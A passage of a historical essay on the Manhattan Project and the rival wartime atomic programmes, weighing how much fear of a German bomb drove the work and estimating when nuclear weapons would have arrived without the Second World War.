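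The Alsos mission finally investigated the German project thoroughly, even testing river water for radioactivity. Goudsmit later called the project "small-time stuff", but Groves seems not to have been entirely convinced of that until the spring.

Work on the American bomb did not slow down. Employment peaked in June 1944, the month Stimson started talking about the race in the past tense. This is weak evidence on its own, because many of those workers were finishing plants the Army had begun in 1943. The switch from the plutonium gun to implosion a month later is stronger evidence. The project's leaders could have settled for the uranium bomb, but they took on a huge new technical effort several months after the British had told them that Germany was not a serious competitor. Groves could still say then that he wasn't sure about Germany. By the end of the year he had almost lost that excuse,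 and according to Makhijani, the ALSOS findings made no difference to the work.

### Why the project outlived its first reason

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, was the only scientist who left once the German threat had gone. He had joined because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. "My scenario never envisaged that we should use it," he wrote in 1985, in an article excerpted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005). In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him because Soviet soldiers were dying by the thousands to defeat Germany. He stayed, unhappily, because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, according to Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009). When he learned in late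 1944 that they had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat's departure is an imperfect test of how much fear of Germany mattered. He described it four decades later, and the remark about the Soviets and his talks with Niels Bohr about a future arms race had already troubled him before he left. But whatever his motives, the number of people who stayed is striking. Ord cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the project.

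Rotblat asked colleagues why they had not left too. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide what to do with their work. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said near the end of his life that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

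The people in charge had aims that never depended on a German bomb. On 5 May 1943 the project's Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first weapon and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. Its members reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told Makhijani half a century later that he was amazed by this. He and his colleagues had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

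One early meeting is limited evidence. Makhijani calls the discussion a blue-sky exercise, and in August 1943 the same committee warned that Germany might get a usable bomb first if the war dragged on. Groves wrote in April 1945 that Japan "was always expected to be" the target, but by then Germany was collapsing and Japan was the only target left. Wellerstein sees some indications that Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany had one been ready in early 1945. Still, the 1943 minutes show that senior officials were thinking of the bomb as a weapon to use, not only as a deterrent, well before they stopped worrying about Germany. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration", although almost nobody thought Japan could build its own.

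By then officials also needed a result to justify the money they had spent because of Germany, even without a German threat. Senator Harry Truman had tried to investigate the mysterious project in 1944 and complained to Stimson when he could not. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded Congress would investigate nothing, and if it failed Congress would investigate nothing else. James Byrnes, who ran Roosevelt's Office of War Mobilization, warned the president in March 1945 that a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism".

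In a note of 27 March 1945, which Byers quotes, Groves recorded that he and the Undersecretary of War had agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves added that flinching from using the bomb would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

The project's managers also stayed in a hurry, because they now had a different deadline. Ord notes that they scheduled the work to have the bombs ready before the war ended, and were willing to pay whatever that took. They had at first feared that Germany would finish before them, but by 1945 the danger was that Japan would surrender before the bombs were ready.

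The effect of removing the fear therefore depends heavily on when we remove it. Without it in early 1940, there might have been no Frisch–Peierls memorandum and no MAUD report. In mid-1942, before the Army had broken ground, learning that Germany was not close to a bomb might have led to a smaller or slower American programme, although Bush's other argument, that the bomb could decide the war, would still have applied. When that news did arrive, by the end of 1944, only one physicist changed his plans because of it.

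### Was it a mistake?

Einstein's regret over his 1939 letter has become the standard expression of remorse about the bomb. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, treats it as a warning. It argues that well-meaning scientists pushed for a crash programme against a rival who was not running one, and that the main result was that nuclear weapons arrived sooner, perhaps by a decade. The essay is right that the scientists' advocacy was necessary. But it describes the letter as a call for a Manhattan Project, which overstates both the letter and its effect. If Wellerstein is right about the letter, the bomb would have arrived at about the same time even if Einstein had done nothing.

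Ord defends the decision to race, given what people knew at the time. Germany had organised its uranium work early and had the industrial capacity, as it later showed by spending more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. The worst outcome was Hitler having atomic bombs when no opponent could retaliate in kind, and an Allied bomb was reasonable insurance against that. Ord concedes that signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German programme, so racing probably made a German bomb a little more likely. Wellerstein agrees that the fears were arguably reasonable up to 1942, when the two countries were in similar positions.

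That defence works for the decisions of 1941 and 1942, but it doesn't excuse how long the Americans took to check what Germany was doing. In an alarmed memo of June 1942, Compton asked for more intelligence on Germany as well as a faster bomb programme. Groves set up a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943, when the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were already under construction.

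## How close did the other wartime programmes come?

None of the other wartime programmes came close to a bomb. Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan all looked into building one, and their scientists worked out much of the necessary physics, but only the United States built factories that could make enough fissile material. Ord calls the wartime efforts "something of a natural experiment", because all five powers attempted the same thing. Comparing them should help show which steps limited progress towards a bomb.

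### What every programme needed

Ord sets out the prerequisites for a bomb in a diagram. He connects some with "and", meaning that a programme has to complete all of them, and others with "or", meaning that one is enough. In outline, a bomb requires:

- the basic concepts, which are fission and the chain reaction; *and*
- a major political commitment; *and*
- at least one of two weapons:
  - a uranium-235 bomb, which needs the idea of using fast neutrons, natural uranium, a working method of separating the isotopes, and a gun-type design; *or*
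  - a plutonium bomb, which needs the idea itself, an efficient reactor layout, natural uranium, either graphite or heavy water (water made with deuterium) as a moderator, a working reactor, a chemical plant to extract the plutonium, and an implosion design.

Nothing can replace political commitment, but a programme can survive a failure on an "or" branch, where any one of several options is enough. For example, Britain and Germany both gave up on graphite as a reactor moderator, but heavy water would also have worked.

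Ord also grades each step by difficulty, from those almost any major power could finish within a year to those that required the largest industrial project ever undertaken. He based the grades partly on how many programmes failed at each step, so using them to explain those failures would be circular. The "and" and "or" structure is more useful, because it shows whether a programme had an alternative when it got stuck at a step.

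### Where Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan stopped

| Programme | Commitment | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Too little spare industry; its scientists joined the American project |
| Soviet Union | Small before the German invasion; moderate from 1943 | The invasion, a mistake about reactor layout, and a shortage of uranium |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941, with about 100 researchers | Little urgency and a shortage of uranium |
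| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | No workable bomb concept, and too little uranium and heavy water |
| United States | Major from September 1942 | None that stopped it |

Britain had the right idea for a uranium bomb before anyone else, but Ord judges that it lacked the industrial capacity to produce the fissile material during the war. In 1943 it sent scientists to Los Alamos instead. Groves later called British help "helpful but not vital", but also said that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

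According to Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the Soviet project began with a newspaper cutting. In May 1940 *The New York Times* ran a front-page story about uranium research at Columbia and said that German scientists had orders to drop all other work. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, posted the cutting to his father Vladimir, a leading Soviet mineralogist, and by the end of July the Soviet Academy of Sciences had a uranium commission. That October two physicists in Kharkiv proposed a bomb that would use explosives to bring separate portions of uranium together. Military experts rejected the idea as unrealistic, and in April 1941 the head of the uranium commission also turned it down, calling the practical use of atomic energy a more or less distant aim. Germany invaded two months later, and the work stopped.

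The news that a bomb was feasible could set off a crash programme only in a country that could spare the resources. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in the British government, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. According to Ord, the Soviets had it at about the same time as the American scientists, or slightly earlier. In the United States the report helped win a major government commitment within about a year. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival, and in 1943 its programme still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

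Soviet physicists had also assumed that a reactor's uranium and moderator should form a uniform mixture. That design needs enriched uranium, which they didn't have. Spies reported in 1943 that natural uranium would work, and the physicists almost immediately found the efficient layout, a lattice of uranium lumps spaced through the moderator. Getting enough uranium was harder, because they had a couple of tonnes and a graphite reactor needs about 50.

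Of the wartime programmes, Japan's was the least driven by fear of a rival's bomb. Its leading nuclear physicist, Yoshio Nishina, had built the first cyclotron outside the United States, a particle accelerator that was then the best tool for making new isotopes. Nishina didn't lobby his government, but in the early summer of 1940 he happened to share a train with an army general, Takeo Yasuda, and told him about fission. By October Yasuda had a twenty-page report, which concluded that Japan could get enough uranium, but he waited until April 1941 to ask for a study of the chain reaction. Plokhy attributes the slow pace to the lack of a lobby of frightened or ambitious scientists, and to a government that saw no threat from a foreign bomb. This fits the view that fear speeds up development but doesn't prove it, because uranium turned out to be scarce after all, and a frightened Japan might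 have got no further.

### Could Germany have built a bomb?

Germany started first. In September 1939 its Army Ordnance Office took over the uranium work and had physicists released from military service to do it. In the spring of 1942 Heisenberg's group in Leipzig built a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, slightly before Fermi's group did the same. But Popp and colleagues point out that the Leipzig experiment was much smaller. It used about 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water, while Fermi's used some 32,000 kilograms of graphite. By December Fermi had more than 350,000 kilograms of graphite.

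To find out what Germany could have done, Popp and colleagues avoid inventing a German bomb project and scale from two real ones. The Manhattan Project gives them the costs, labour and time that a bomb required, and the V-2 rocket shows how much Germany could devote to a single new weapon. Each cost about 2 billion in its own currency. They use an exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, and put the German economy of 1940 at about 44% of the size of the American one:

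2 billion marks ÷ 2.5 = $0.8 billion

$0.8 billion ÷ 0.44 ≈ $1.8 billion

The first figure is what the V-2 cost in dollars. The second is what the United States would have had to spend for an equal effort relative to the size of its economy, and it is close to the cost of the Manhattan Project. Popp and colleagues therefore conclude that the two projects were about equal burdens on their countries' economies. By these figures, Germany spent less than half as many dollars on the V-2 as the United States spent on the bomb, which contradicts Ord's statement that Germany spent more. Ord gives no amounts, so he may have used a higher estimate of the V-2's cost.

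For the cost of copying an American plant, the plain dollar figure is the one to use, since a reactor needs the same concrete and steel in a small economy as in a large one. At the same exchange rate, the main American sites compare with the V-2 as follows:

| Site | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share of V-2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | About 50% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | $74 million | About 10% |
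| Oak Ridge (mainly enriched uranium) | $1.2 billion | About 150% |

So Germany could have paid for a plutonium programme by giving up part of the V-2. Popp and colleagues judge that a uranium bomb was completely out of reach, partly because they put Oak Ridge at three times the cost of the V-2. At their own exchange rate, it cost one and a half times as much, which is huge but not obviously impossible. Their other objections are stronger. Oak Ridge used close to 1% of American electricity, which would have been about 3% of Germany's, and Allied bombers could hardly have missed a site that size.

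Germany also had no working enrichment method. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth gave up on thermal diffusion in 1941 and turned to centrifuges, but shortages and air raids delayed them. Ord thinks wartime engineers could have made centrifuges work, because the later improvements were fairly minor. Popp and colleagues answer that today's centrifuges took many years of research on materials. Even if Ord is right, Germany would have had to build and run a large plant before the war ended.

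A shortage of labour would probably not have stopped Germany from making plutonium. Hanford needed an average workforce of 22,500, though DuPont, which built it, had to hire more than 94,000 people to maintain that number. Popp and colleagues take the roughly 60,000 forced labourers and concentration camp prisoners used for the V-2 as the upper limit for a German bomb project. They say 20,000 of them died, and expect that prisoners would have done the radioactive work without adequate protection. The historian Michael Neufeld, interviewed in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), estimates that up to 25,000 people died in the whole camp system, at least 10,000 of them because of the V-2. On either estimate, the regime was willing to work people to death for a new weapon. But prisoners could not replace the physicists, chemists and engineers the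 Americans had.

Time was the tightest limit on a German bomb. German scientists learned in June 1940, from an openly published paper by American physicists, that uranium in a reactor would turn into a long-lived new element, later named plutonium. To change the course of the war, Germany would have needed several bombs before the Normandy landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. The Americans did three years of research before the Army took charge, then took another three years to produce their first four bombs. Germany would have had about four years for both stages. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun a concerted effort by about mid-1940, and that even then success was very unlikely.

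Germany had too little heavy water and uranium to make a plutonium bomb likely. A reactor that the Americans started in May 1944 used about 6,300 kilograms of heavy water, while Heisenberg's last experiment, in 1945, contained only about 1,400. Even the American reactor ran at just 0.3 megawatts. At three-quarters of a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, it would have needed more than 70 years to make the 6 kilograms for one bomb. A 100-megawatt reactor could have made that much in 80 days. Germany produced some 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal during the whole war, while the Americans' pilot reactor at Oak Ridge alone held 100,000. A serious German programme would have increased production, but it would have started from almost nothing and probably had to work in rock caverns to escape the bombing, while still working out the chemistry of plutonium.

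Mid-1940 was also when Germany had the least reason to start. It had just defeated France, so a bomb seemed unnecessary, and no rival seemed close to building one.

### How hard did the German scientists try?

Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, thinks that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), which Popp and colleagues quote, he says the Nazi state did not try, in the sense of mounting an industrial effort on the necessary scale, but he thinks the scientists did, in the sense of working as hard as they could with the materials they had. In his account, a new weapon had low priority while Germany was winning, and once the war turned against Germany, the Army needed quicker results. In early 1942 the Army handed the work to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body.

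Popp and colleagues reject the second half of this. Their best evidence is the Army's own review of February 1942, which drew on 140 secret reports. Its introduction and conclusion praise the new element as an explosive, but its technical chapters describe no work on that element or on splitting uranium-235 with fast neutrons, which is how a bomb works. Nobody had written an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Plokhy reports that Heisenberg calculated in December 1939 that a bomb would need hundreds of tons of nearly pure uranium-235, while Popp and colleagues believe he never tried to work out a critical mass. On either account, officials never received an estimate that would have justified building a plant.

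German physicists still published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in open journals during the war. Britain secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in 1945, and their reactions to Hiroshima showed how little they understood about the weapon, though Walker attributes Heisenberg's ignorance to temporary confusion.

Some of the evidence favours Walker. He has written that nobody tried harder than Otto Hahn to produce plutonium. Popp and colleagues reply that Hahn could not have succeeded, because Germany had no suitable cyclotron. That is a good explanation for his failure, but it doesn't show that he wasn't trying. On the other hand, Germany had captured a working cyclotron in Copenhagen, and Heisenberg helped block plans to move it to Germany, which is hard to reconcile with scientists doing everything they could.

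I find Popp and colleagues more convincing about what work was missing than about why it was missing. They admit that they can only speculate about motives, and that Heisenberg's assignment was to develop a reactor, not a bomb. The dispute still affects the counterfactual. If Walker is right, more money in 1940 might have been enough to start a real bomb programme, whereas Popp and colleagues' account implies that someone would first have had to work out what to spend it on.

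The German work on graphite is also disputed. Ord treats the German measurement, which made graphite look useless as a moderator, as a mistake. According to Popp and colleagues, recent research has found that the measurement was correct for German graphite, which contained more impurities than the American kind. On that account, the Germans erred only if they concluded that no graphite would work. Had Fermi published his result, they might have looked for a purer supply. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

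### How Germany reacted to American work

German scientists worried about an American bomb too. Heisenberg wrote after the war that his government became interested in nuclear physics when it heard, at about the time war broke out, that the American military was funding atomic research. Plokhy can't identify what news he meant, since Washington had not yet funded a bomb. But American newspapers had printed alarming stories, including a *New York Times* report in April 1939 that a bit of uranium could wreck New York. That month, Harteck warned the German military that the first country to use a nuclear explosive would have "an unsurpassable advantage".

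This early fear helped to start the project but not to expand it. By the autumn of 1941 Heisenberg believed that Germany couldn't build a bomb before the war ended but that the United States, with its larger economy, might. He went to occupied Copenhagen to see Niels Bohr rather than demanding factories, and according to Plokhy he may have hoped for an international moratorium on atomic weapons. Bohr suspected a German attempt to learn about American research and cut the conversation short. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, became convinced that pursuing a German bomb was futile and backed the V-2 instead.

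German leaders never learned how large the American project was. The contractor for the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge interviewed about 400,000 people for construction jobs, yet Popp and colleagues find no sign that German intelligence knew or wanted to know. Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its programme if it had had good information in 1942. That may be right, but an expansion then would have come about two years too late to produce a bomb in time. Heisenberg's case suggests that a rival's lead can discourage people as well as frighten them into working faster.

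### What the comparison can say about peacetime

The five programmes were less separate than Ord's phrase "natural experiment" suggests. The British report prompted the Americans to act, and the Americans corrected the British on graphite. Soviet spies gave their country's programme the idea of using plutonium. Allied saboteurs repeatedly attacked the Norwegian plant that made Germany's heavy water. So we can't treat the programmes as five independent attempts and infer from the one success that a bomb had a one-in-five chance.

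All five countries were at war by the end of 1941, so we can't use the comparison to work out how long a government at peace would have waited before paying for a bomb. War could slow the work as well as speed it up. It halted Soviet research, left Britain without spare industry, and led the German army to give up on projects that wouldn't produce results in time. The United States had the largest economy and no enemy bombers overhead, so it had the urgency of war with little of the destruction. In peacetime, the other four would have had less reason to build a bomb, but they would also have avoided some of their biggest obstacles.

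The scientific mistakes would probably have mattered less in peacetime. By 1941, physicists somewhere had the right answer about graphite, reactor layout and fast neutrons, and without wartime secrecy they would normally have published it. Only one of the five governments built the factories, even though scientists in Britain and Germany had also warned of a foreign bomb. Without the war, the date of the first bomb would have depended mostly on when some government with enough industry decided to pay for it.

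## When would the atomic bomb have come without the war?

Without the Second World War, the atomic bomb would probably have come at least several years later, but nobody seems to have estimated the date carefully. The published estimates are mostly single remarks in interviews, essays and blog posts. We can still test the reasons behind them against the history of fission research and the experience of countries that built bombs after 1945.

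### What people have estimated

Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, studied how scientists, mostly American ones, reacted in 1939 to the discovery of fission. They found it was common knowledge that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer. But nuclear physicists thought it too distant to consider carefully, and assumed that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation, which, taken literally, suggests roughly the 1960s. They expected this before Frisch and Peierls had worked out how little uranium-235 a bomb needed.

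In the podcast interview *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, Patel asked Rhodes, who wrote one of the best-known histories of the project, whether the bomb might never have come without the war. Rhodes called it "essentially inevitable", though "maybe not so quickly", and gave no date. This is a historian's considered judgement, not the result of a study. He points out that every country with the necessary industry started thinking about a bomb as soon as it heard about fission. He also argues that countries had to build one because a rival such as Hitler might get it first and dominate the rest. His case that the bomb would have come without the war therefore still seems to depend on states fearing each other.

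In *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* (Science News, 2020), the science writer Tom Siegfried argues from physics alone that the bomb was inevitable once scientists knew it was possible. He follows the discoveries from radioactivity in 1896 through the nucleus in 1911 and the neutron in 1932 to fission. His argument is persuasive about the idea of a bomb but much less so about the bomb itself, since a government could have known of all these discoveries without building a plant like Hanford. Not all the physicists behaved as if the bomb was inevitable, either. Siegfried reports that Bethe at first considered the project a "boondoggle" and preferred to work on radar.

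All specific estimates are conjecture. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* suggests a delay of perhaps a decade, which would put the first test in about 1955. It argues that a project costing 0.4% of GDP in its peak year would have been harder to justify outside the war, and that the Soviet Union caught up in four years only through espionage. But it also notes that the Apollo programme reached the same share of GDP without a world war. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union at the time, so a rival may be enough to make a government spend this much.

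The computer scientist Boaz Barak expects a delay of "several years", after which several countries would probably have built bombs at about the same time (*Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, Windows on Theory, 2023). Like Belfield, he doesn't show how he arrived at his figure. The London Review of Books' review of Graham Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* opens with an invented history in which Churchill drops the first atomic bomb on Berlin on 1 July 1947. The war is still going on in that history, so we can't learn much about peacetime from it.

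### Fission could have come four years earlier

Fission was discovered before the war, so the war had no effect on the discovery, but luck had a large effect. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it.

That year Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and found several new kinds of radioactivity. They concluded that they had made elements heavier than uranium. Pearson describes how the German chemist Ida Noddack objected almost immediately that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Fermi knew of her suggestion and did nothing about it. His colleague Emilio Segrè later said this may have been because people distrusted Noddack and her husband, who had wrongly claimed to have discovered another element.

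Physicists also had a theoretical reason to ignore her. They assumed that an incoming neutron interacted with one small cluster of particles inside the nucleus and knocked it out. The cluster had to get through an electrical barrier to escape, and its chance of doing so fell exponentially as its charge approached that of the rest of the nucleus. For uranium, the theory implied that a split into equal halves was 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely as the ejection of an alpha particle, which is a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. The assumption was wrong because a captured neutron can share its energy with the whole nucleus and set all of it vibrating.

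Several people came close to discovering fission by accident. Fermi measured the electrical pulses from uranium under neutron bombardment, the method Frisch used to confirm fission in January 1939. But Fermi was looking for alpha particles produced by the bombardment, so he had wrapped his sample in aluminium foil to block the ones uranium emits naturally. The foil also stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently saw the large pulses that fission produces and blamed their electronics. In 1936 Strassmann claimed to have found barium, the element that would reveal fission two years later, and Meitner told him to throw his results in the garbage.

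Segrè and Edoardo Amaldi, another of Fermi's collaborators, each thought that fission could have been discovered as early as 1935. This is one of the better counterfactuals about the bomb because it requires changing so little of the history. The equipment already existed, and Pearson notes that Frisch's experiment would have been no harder in 1935 than in 1939.

A discovery in 1935 would have given governments more years of peace in which to ignore it, so adding the American six and a half years doesn't give a reliable date of 1941 for the bomb. Pearson thinks that finding fission even two years earlier would almost certainly have changed the war, and might conceivably have prevented it. A sheet of foil may have delayed the idea by four years, about as long as Barak's "several years", and that is mainly a reason not to date a peacetime bomb too precisely.

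Fission would probably not have stayed undiscovered for many more years, because groups in both Paris and Berlin were already puzzling over experiments with uranium. By July 1938, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić in Paris had found a product of uranium that behaved like lanthanum. It was lanthanum, but they could not fit it into the accepted theory.

### Who would have paid in peacetime?

By the early 1940s, physicists would probably have known from open journals that a bomb was feasible. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published their theory of fission on the day Germany invaded Poland. According to Science News, it implied that the undiscovered element 94, later called plutonium, would split especially well. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used a method that Peierls had published openly to calculate a critical mass of 10 kilograms, according to David Holloway, the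 leading historian of the Soviet bomb (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Their paper went unpublished only because Germany invaded the Soviet Union. In peacetime, colleagues abroad would presumably have read it and seen that an aircraft could carry such a bomb.

Finding the money would have been much harder. Before the war, nuclear physicists lived on university salaries, philanthropy and small government grants. In *Spencer Weart's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Weart describes how Marie Curie toured the United States to raise money for a single gram of radium, and little girls sent in their pennies. Her son-in-law Frédéric Joliot, who later led the Paris work on the chain reaction, nearly left research in 1930 because he couldn't find a post. Support for French science improved in the later 1930s under a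 left-wing government, and Joliot began installing a cyclotron. Funding on this scale might have paid for a research reactor after some years, but it was far too little for a plutonium factory.

In Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias describes how the bomb might have come by way of civilian reactors. He imagines that the German government of 1930 fights the Depression successfully and Hitler never comes to power. In that world, nobody sees the first fission experiments and decides that the government must spend heavily on them. Scientists build research reactors over several years, someone asks whether the technology could make electricity cheaper, and military uses follow later. He compares this to the internal combustion engine, which nobody developed to power tanks. Yglesias gives no date for a bomb.

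His path is plausible because any reactor running on natural uranium makes plutonium, whether or not its owners want a weapon. A country with power reactors would already have trained the engineers and paid for a good part of what a bomb requires. But if commercial reactors would have come later without the war, as he believes, a bomb that depended on them could hardly have arrived before the 1960s. Calder Hall in Britain, which Yglesias calls the world's first nuclear power station, opened in 1956, and its main purpose was to make plutonium for bombs.

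But an army wouldn't have had to wait for the electricity industry. Harteck in Germany and Thomson in Britain both alerted their governments in April 1939, when their countries were still at peace. Yglesias imagines a world without Hitler as well as without the war, which removes most of the reason for those warnings. If Hitler had stayed in power without starting a war, other governments would still have feared Germany, which had excellent physicists, and might well have committed to a bomb in the 1940s.

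### An illustrative calculation

We can get a rough sense of how long a peacetime government might have needed to pay for a bomb. Suppose that everything cost what it did in the war, and that the government spent the same amount each year:

years = total cost ÷ spending per year

| What the government pays for | Total cost | Spending per year | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Manhattan Project | $2 billion | $100 million | 20 |
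| Hanford only | $390 million | $50 million | About 8 |
| Hanford and Los Alamos | $464 million | $50 million | About 9 |
| Hanford only | $390 million | $5 million | 78 |

The $100 million and $50 million budgets are hypothetical. The last row uses roughly what the United States spent per year, on average, in the three years before September 1942.

This method probably overstates the time because, as Windows on Theory points out, much of the wartime cost came from haste. A patient government could have tried one approach first.

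A country at peace could also have built smaller plants. Each of the three 250-megawatt reactors at Hanford made 0.75 grams of plutonium per megawatt per day, or about 190 grams a day, enough for a Nagasaki-type bomb in 34 days. A reactor with a tenth of the power would have needed about 11 months, which is fast enough without a war. The smaller reactor would have cost less, although probably more than a tenth as much.

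Other omissions have the opposite effect, since the Hanford figure excludes the uranium, the early research and any failures along the way. Money is also a poor measure of the scientific work. Ord distinguishes "insight", which needs very talented people, from "grind", which needs money and labour. Research took only about 8% of the American budget, but he thinks no country could have found many more elite scientists during those years. In peacetime, most of the scientists would have stayed in their universities and worked on whatever interested them.

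A steady budget is unrealistic too. Most of the American money went on construction, and a half-built reactor produces no plutonium. After four years at $50 million a year, a government would have had an unfinished plant, no bomb and no proof that one was possible. A new finance minister might easily have cancelled the project. But a successful research reactor, or news of one abroad, could have persuaded the government to spend much more.

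More importantly, this calculation covers only the time after a government funds the project. A government that started in 1945 and took eight years would have had a bomb in 1953, but we can't tell from the costs whether it would have started in 1945 or in 1965.

### What the post-war programmes can tell us

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. None of them was fighting a world war at the time. Britain took nearly six years from its decision in January 1947 to build a bomb. France and China decided in the mid-1950s, and France took roughly five years and China roughly ten. These times suggest that a capable state could build a bomb in five to ten years without wartime urgency.

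All four knew that a bomb worked, which the first builder of a peacetime bomb would not have known. Ord compares the situation before Hiroshima to an auction in which every bidder pays, even the losers. A government had to decide how much to spend without knowing whether it could afford a bomb, and if it spent too little, it lost all the money it had put in. Hiroshima removed that uncertainty. Even Heisenberg, who had not believed a bomb was practical, quickly worked out how one could have been made once he heard the news.

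Britain started with more than this because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but it lost some of that advantage when the US Congress prohibited sharing nuclear information with foreigners in 1946 (*Churchill's Bomb*, Physics Today's review of Farmelo's book). The British case is therefore evidence about how long it takes to repeat a known process with limited help. It doesn't show when Britain would have decided to start if no American bomb had existed.

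The Soviet case is more revealing because Holloway has documents from both before and after Hiroshima. By May 1945 the Soviet leadership had the MAUD report and much information from spies in the Manhattan Project. Even so, the head of the secret police, Lavrentiy Beria, and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, asked Stalin only for a modest expansion, with about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. He later told Kurchatov to build it "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in one way or another, many of them mining uranium in East Germany.

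The Soviet case is the best evidence that governments could know a lot about the bomb and still not pay for one. Stalin had good scientists and excellent intelligence, yet he kept the work small until a rival had used the weapon. The war against Germany explains part of the delay, since he had more urgent uses for his resources. But the May 1945 request, made after Germany's defeat, was still for laboratory work.

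The Soviet test in August 1949 surprised the Americans, but Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb by 1947. A serious shortage of uranium slowed the work. Kurchatov reckoned that a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Soviet scientists found hidden in a German town, saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The later reactor for making plutonium broke down and closed for a year. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books in 1995, still thought four years was impressive for a devastated country with a much smaller industrial base than America's.

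Estimates of how much the spies helped vary widely. Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports Holloway's view that stolen secrets saved the Soviets "months or even years", and Barak cites Rhodes's estimate of probably two years. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, says in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) that espionage helped Soviet scientists much more than they admitted, partly by keeping them from following false leads. The spy Klaus Fuchs, for example, told them about the spontaneous fission that made a plutonium gun impossible, before they had any plutonium to test. But Khariton's team couldn't be sure Fuchs's description of the bomb was reliable, so they checked everything themselves.

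If spying saved two years, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in about 1951 without it. That estimate still includes the effects of Hiroshima and the crash programme that followed, so it does not apply to a world without the war. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have gone on without the intelligence, only more slowly, but adds that they would also have lacked "the challenge of Hiroshima". Judging by what Beria and Kurchatov asked for in May 1945, that would have delayed them far more than losing the intelligence.

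### How uranium enrichment became cheap

If no government had been willing to pay for a plant like Oak Ridge in the 1940s, enriching uranium would still have become cheaper eventually, mainly because of the gas centrifuge. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges and abandoned them. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises research by the physicist and historian R. Scott Kemp on how this happened. In 1941 the Americans gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, but they left all the work to one laboratory, under Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia. Beams could not make his machines reliable, and the Army dropped them in 1944.

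Two physicists held in the Soviet Union after the war, the German Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe, solved the problem in the early 1950s with three changes:

- The spinning cylinder rested on the tip of a needle, like a toy top, so there was almost no friction.
- Loose bearings with weak damping let the cylinder settle around its own centre of mass, where earlier designs had tried to force it to turn on a fixed axis and had shaken badly.
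- Electromagnetic fields turned the cylinder, as in an electric motor.

Kemp found that engineers had invented most of these solutions around the turn of the century, and that all of them predated the Manhattan Project. The machines needed no special materials. This supports Ord's view that wartime engineers could have built working centrifuges, and weakens Popp and colleagues' objection that the technology needed years of research on materials. Ord estimates that the improved machines were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

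Wartime haste may even have delayed the gas centrifuge, a cheaper way to enrich uranium. According to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009), the United States had led the world in centrifuge design but saw no reason after the war to replace diffusion plants that already worked. Without those plants, American engineers would have had more reason to keep developing centrifuges, so a slower programme might have led to a cheaper bomb.

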